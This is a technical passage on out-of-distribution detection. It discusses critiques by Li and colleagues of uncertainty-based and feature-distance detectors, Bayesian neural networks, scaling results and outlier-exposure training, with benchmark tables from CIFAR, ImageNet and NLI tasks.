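Li and colleagues argue that better scores or benchmarks cannot fix the usual detectors. OOD detection has to determine whether an input came from the training distribution, but a classifier's uncertainty is only about which of the known labels fits the input. For example, a network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck because the dog happens to share some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

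Uncertainty can be high on in-distribution inputs and low on out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network should be uncertain. When Li and colleagues used the usual uncertainty scores to distinguish these images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks was about as confident on images of dogs as on images of trucks. Larger ImageNet classifiers did no better than chance at detecting images of striped textures as out-of-distribution.

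Mutual information addresses part of this objection, because it is low for an ambiguous image when all the sampled networks make similarly uncertain predictions. But it is also low for the dogs if all the sampled networks classify them as trucks with high confidence, so it would not detect them.

Scores based on distances between features have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. With dogs as the OOD images, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average had an AUROC of just 0.537. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, which is a case of feature collapse.

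Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to estimate how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the score. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ordinary and OOD images. They tested it on new images from the same two sources and treated any shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no method using those features could remove. Standard detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. When the researchers used the OOD images to choose how many principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so a builder cannot choose them without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

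The oracle is linear, so calling its error "irreducible" is too strong. If the ordinary features form a tight cluster and the OOD features lie evenly on both sides of it, a linear classifier does no better than chance, but distance from the cluster's centre separates the two groups almost perfectly.

The limit is also specific to one set of features, so it applies to a BNN with a distribution over only its last layer, where all the sampled networks share the same features. In a BNN with a distribution over every layer, one sampled network might give dogs the features of cats and another might give them the features of trucks. The networks would then disagree about dogs even though neither could detect them alone. This disagreement is not guaranteed, but the oracle experiment does not rule it out.

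The oracle is still useful for diagnosing why a detector fails. If the oracle separates the OOD images well and the detector does not, the builder should look for a better score. If the oracle also fails, the features are the more likely cause.

### More data and larger models

Li and colleagues have a separate reason for rejecting epistemic uncertainty as a solution. They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior collapses onto one setting of the weights and the epistemic uncertainty vanishes. If epistemic uncertainty were the right measure of whether an input is OOD, no input would then count as OOD.

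They tested this by training a linear last layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior over the layer's weights with the Laplace method. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

This is expected of a linear layer with a fixed number of weights, but in general, whether the uncertainty collapses outside the support depends on the prior. With the exponential kernel, or with a prior that gives substantial weight to the function $r$ from the earlier example, disagreement away from the data remains even with unlimited data.

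More data can also improve a detector for a long time before any collapse. In Raina and Schmah's MNIST results, the AUROC of mutual information rose from 0.867 with 500 images to 0.953 with 5,000. This contradicts the claim by Li and colleagues that Bayesian methods and ensembles get worse at detection as in-distribution data accumulate, though it does not refute the weaker argument about unlimited data.

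Detection improves slowly as models get larger. The next table gives the percentage of OOD images that each model misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. CLIP and DINOv2 are methods of pre-training on very large image collections, and ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Model | ImageNet-OOD: confidence | ImageNet-OOD: largest logit | Textures: confidence | Textures: largest logit |
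|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6 | 68.5 | 54.3 | 44.1 |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

With the better of the two scores, even the strongest model misses about a third of the textures and close to half of ImageNet-OOD. The linear oracle using this model's features still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of the six ordinary detectors did much worse.

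Li and colleagues found even weaker detection with BART, a language model. They used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on ordinary test data. At the same 95% threshold, a detector based on the model's confidence missed 95.6% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 82.6% of those in QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would miss 95%.

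The missing warnings on SNLI are less serious than they look, because its pairs have the same three possible labels and the model may well classify them correctly. If it does, the missing warnings matter only to an operator who wants to know when the source of the text has changed.

These figures for large vision and language models come from single networks, so they do not measure what a posterior would add at this scale.

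### Train on examples of outliers

Ordinary training may not teach a classifier what distinguishes OOD inputs. Outlier exposure tries to fix this by adding unrelated images to the training set and training the network to give all classes equal probability on them. Li and colleagues found that this helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most sets of new classes, but not MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers in training. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, and by over 10% on images of familiar classes under changed conditions.

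They also tried adding an extra class for outliers. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It then detected bottles and cans as outliers, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

An earlier study with a much more varied set of outliers had better results. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) suspected that BNNs lagged behind the best non-Bayesian methods because only those methods had trained on outliers. They used shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers and compared four ways to include them in the likelihood. The simplest is the extra class. Two others label each outlier with equal probabilities for all the known classes. One of these uses a likelihood designed for such labels on all the data, and the other uses it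 only on the outliers. The fourth treats the outlier exposure loss as a likelihood, which amounts to entering each outlier once under every label.

They tested on six OOD sets that they had not used for training or tuning. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent, where lower is better.

| Method | Trained on outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | No | 52.4 | 81.0 |
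| Laplace approximation | No | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Deep ensemble | No | 32.3 | 73.3 |
| Single network, outlier exposure | Yes | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Laplace approximation, outlier exposure | Yes | 23.3 | 53.9 |
| Laplace approximation, extra class | Yes | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| Deep ensemble, extra class | Yes | 17.0 | 44.4 |

Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that BNNs had underperformed because they were not trained on outliers. The table supports this, but it also shows that adding the Laplace approximation changed the FPR95 by only about one point or less, with or without outlier exposure. Without outlier training, the ensemble did improve on the single network. Their baselines do not include a single network with an extra class, so the table cannot show whether the Laplace approximation contributed to the result with that class.

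The posterior may be more useful far from the data. In a two-dimensional example, Kristiadi and colleagues drew the outliers from a square around the training points. A single network trained with outlier exposure was suitably uncertain within the square but overconfident far outside it. The Bayesian versions were less overconfident there, which agrees with the theorems about Gaussian distributions over the weights of ReLU networks.

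Outlier training did not reduce accuracy much in this study. With the extra class, the Laplace approximation's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.0%, compared with 94.8% for the single network. The extra class also worked on CIFAR-10 with outliers that Kristiadi and colleagues made by scrambling and blurring the training images and changing their contrast, giving an FPR95 of 26.4%. On CIFAR-100 this rose to 64.5%, so the photographs were clearly better. In two text-classification tasks, the extra class reduced the Laplace approximation's FPR95 from over 96% to 0.

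The two studies' results are compatible, since a thousand kinds of photograph cover more possibilities than cups and skyscrapers do. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where suitable outliers would come from in specialised fields such as medicine. A detector trained on outliers also needs a different justification, because its success is evidence that the training outliers resembled the test outliers, not that disagreement among networks drawn from a posterior reveals unfamiliar inputs.

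### How far the objection reaches

Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that requires the density of the OOD inputs as well as $p(x)$. In their example, ordinary inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Flagging inputs with a low value of the exact $p(x)$ gives an AUROC of 0.86. Replacing $p(x)$ with a badly wrong model, a Gaussian centred far to the left, raises the AUROC to 0.92 because it ranks the inputs from left to right.

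The example proves that a better model of the ordinary inputs can be a worse detector. But the wrong model detects better only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the exact density's would still be 0.86. A builder who does not know where the OOD inputs will be needs a substitute for the probability that Li and colleagues ask for. Distance from the training data is a reasonable substitute if it matches the stated definition.

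The criticism of learned features also does not apply to a GP with a fixed RBF kernel on the inputs. The GP's variance does not depend on the labels, so training cannot remove the differences between cats and dogs. Its weakness on images is that the kernel measures similarity by pixel distance.

Benchmarks show that classifiers often learn more than their task requires. In Raina and Schmah's experiments with 5,000 digits, mutual information had an AUROC of at least 0.929 on each of the four OOD sets. Kristiadi and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 10.1% for an ensemble trained on house numbers without outliers. Li and colleagues accept that such detectors sometimes get reasonable results, but their argument implies that a good result on one OOD set is weak evidence about another, especially if the other set contains classes that resemble the training classes.

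*Decodable but Not Detectable* adds that some failures come from faulty benchmarks rather than the detectors, but it presents this as complementing the argument, not rebutting it. In its example, cleaning the benchmark removed most of the error, but cleaning would not have helped the network that was trained on cats and then tested on a dog.
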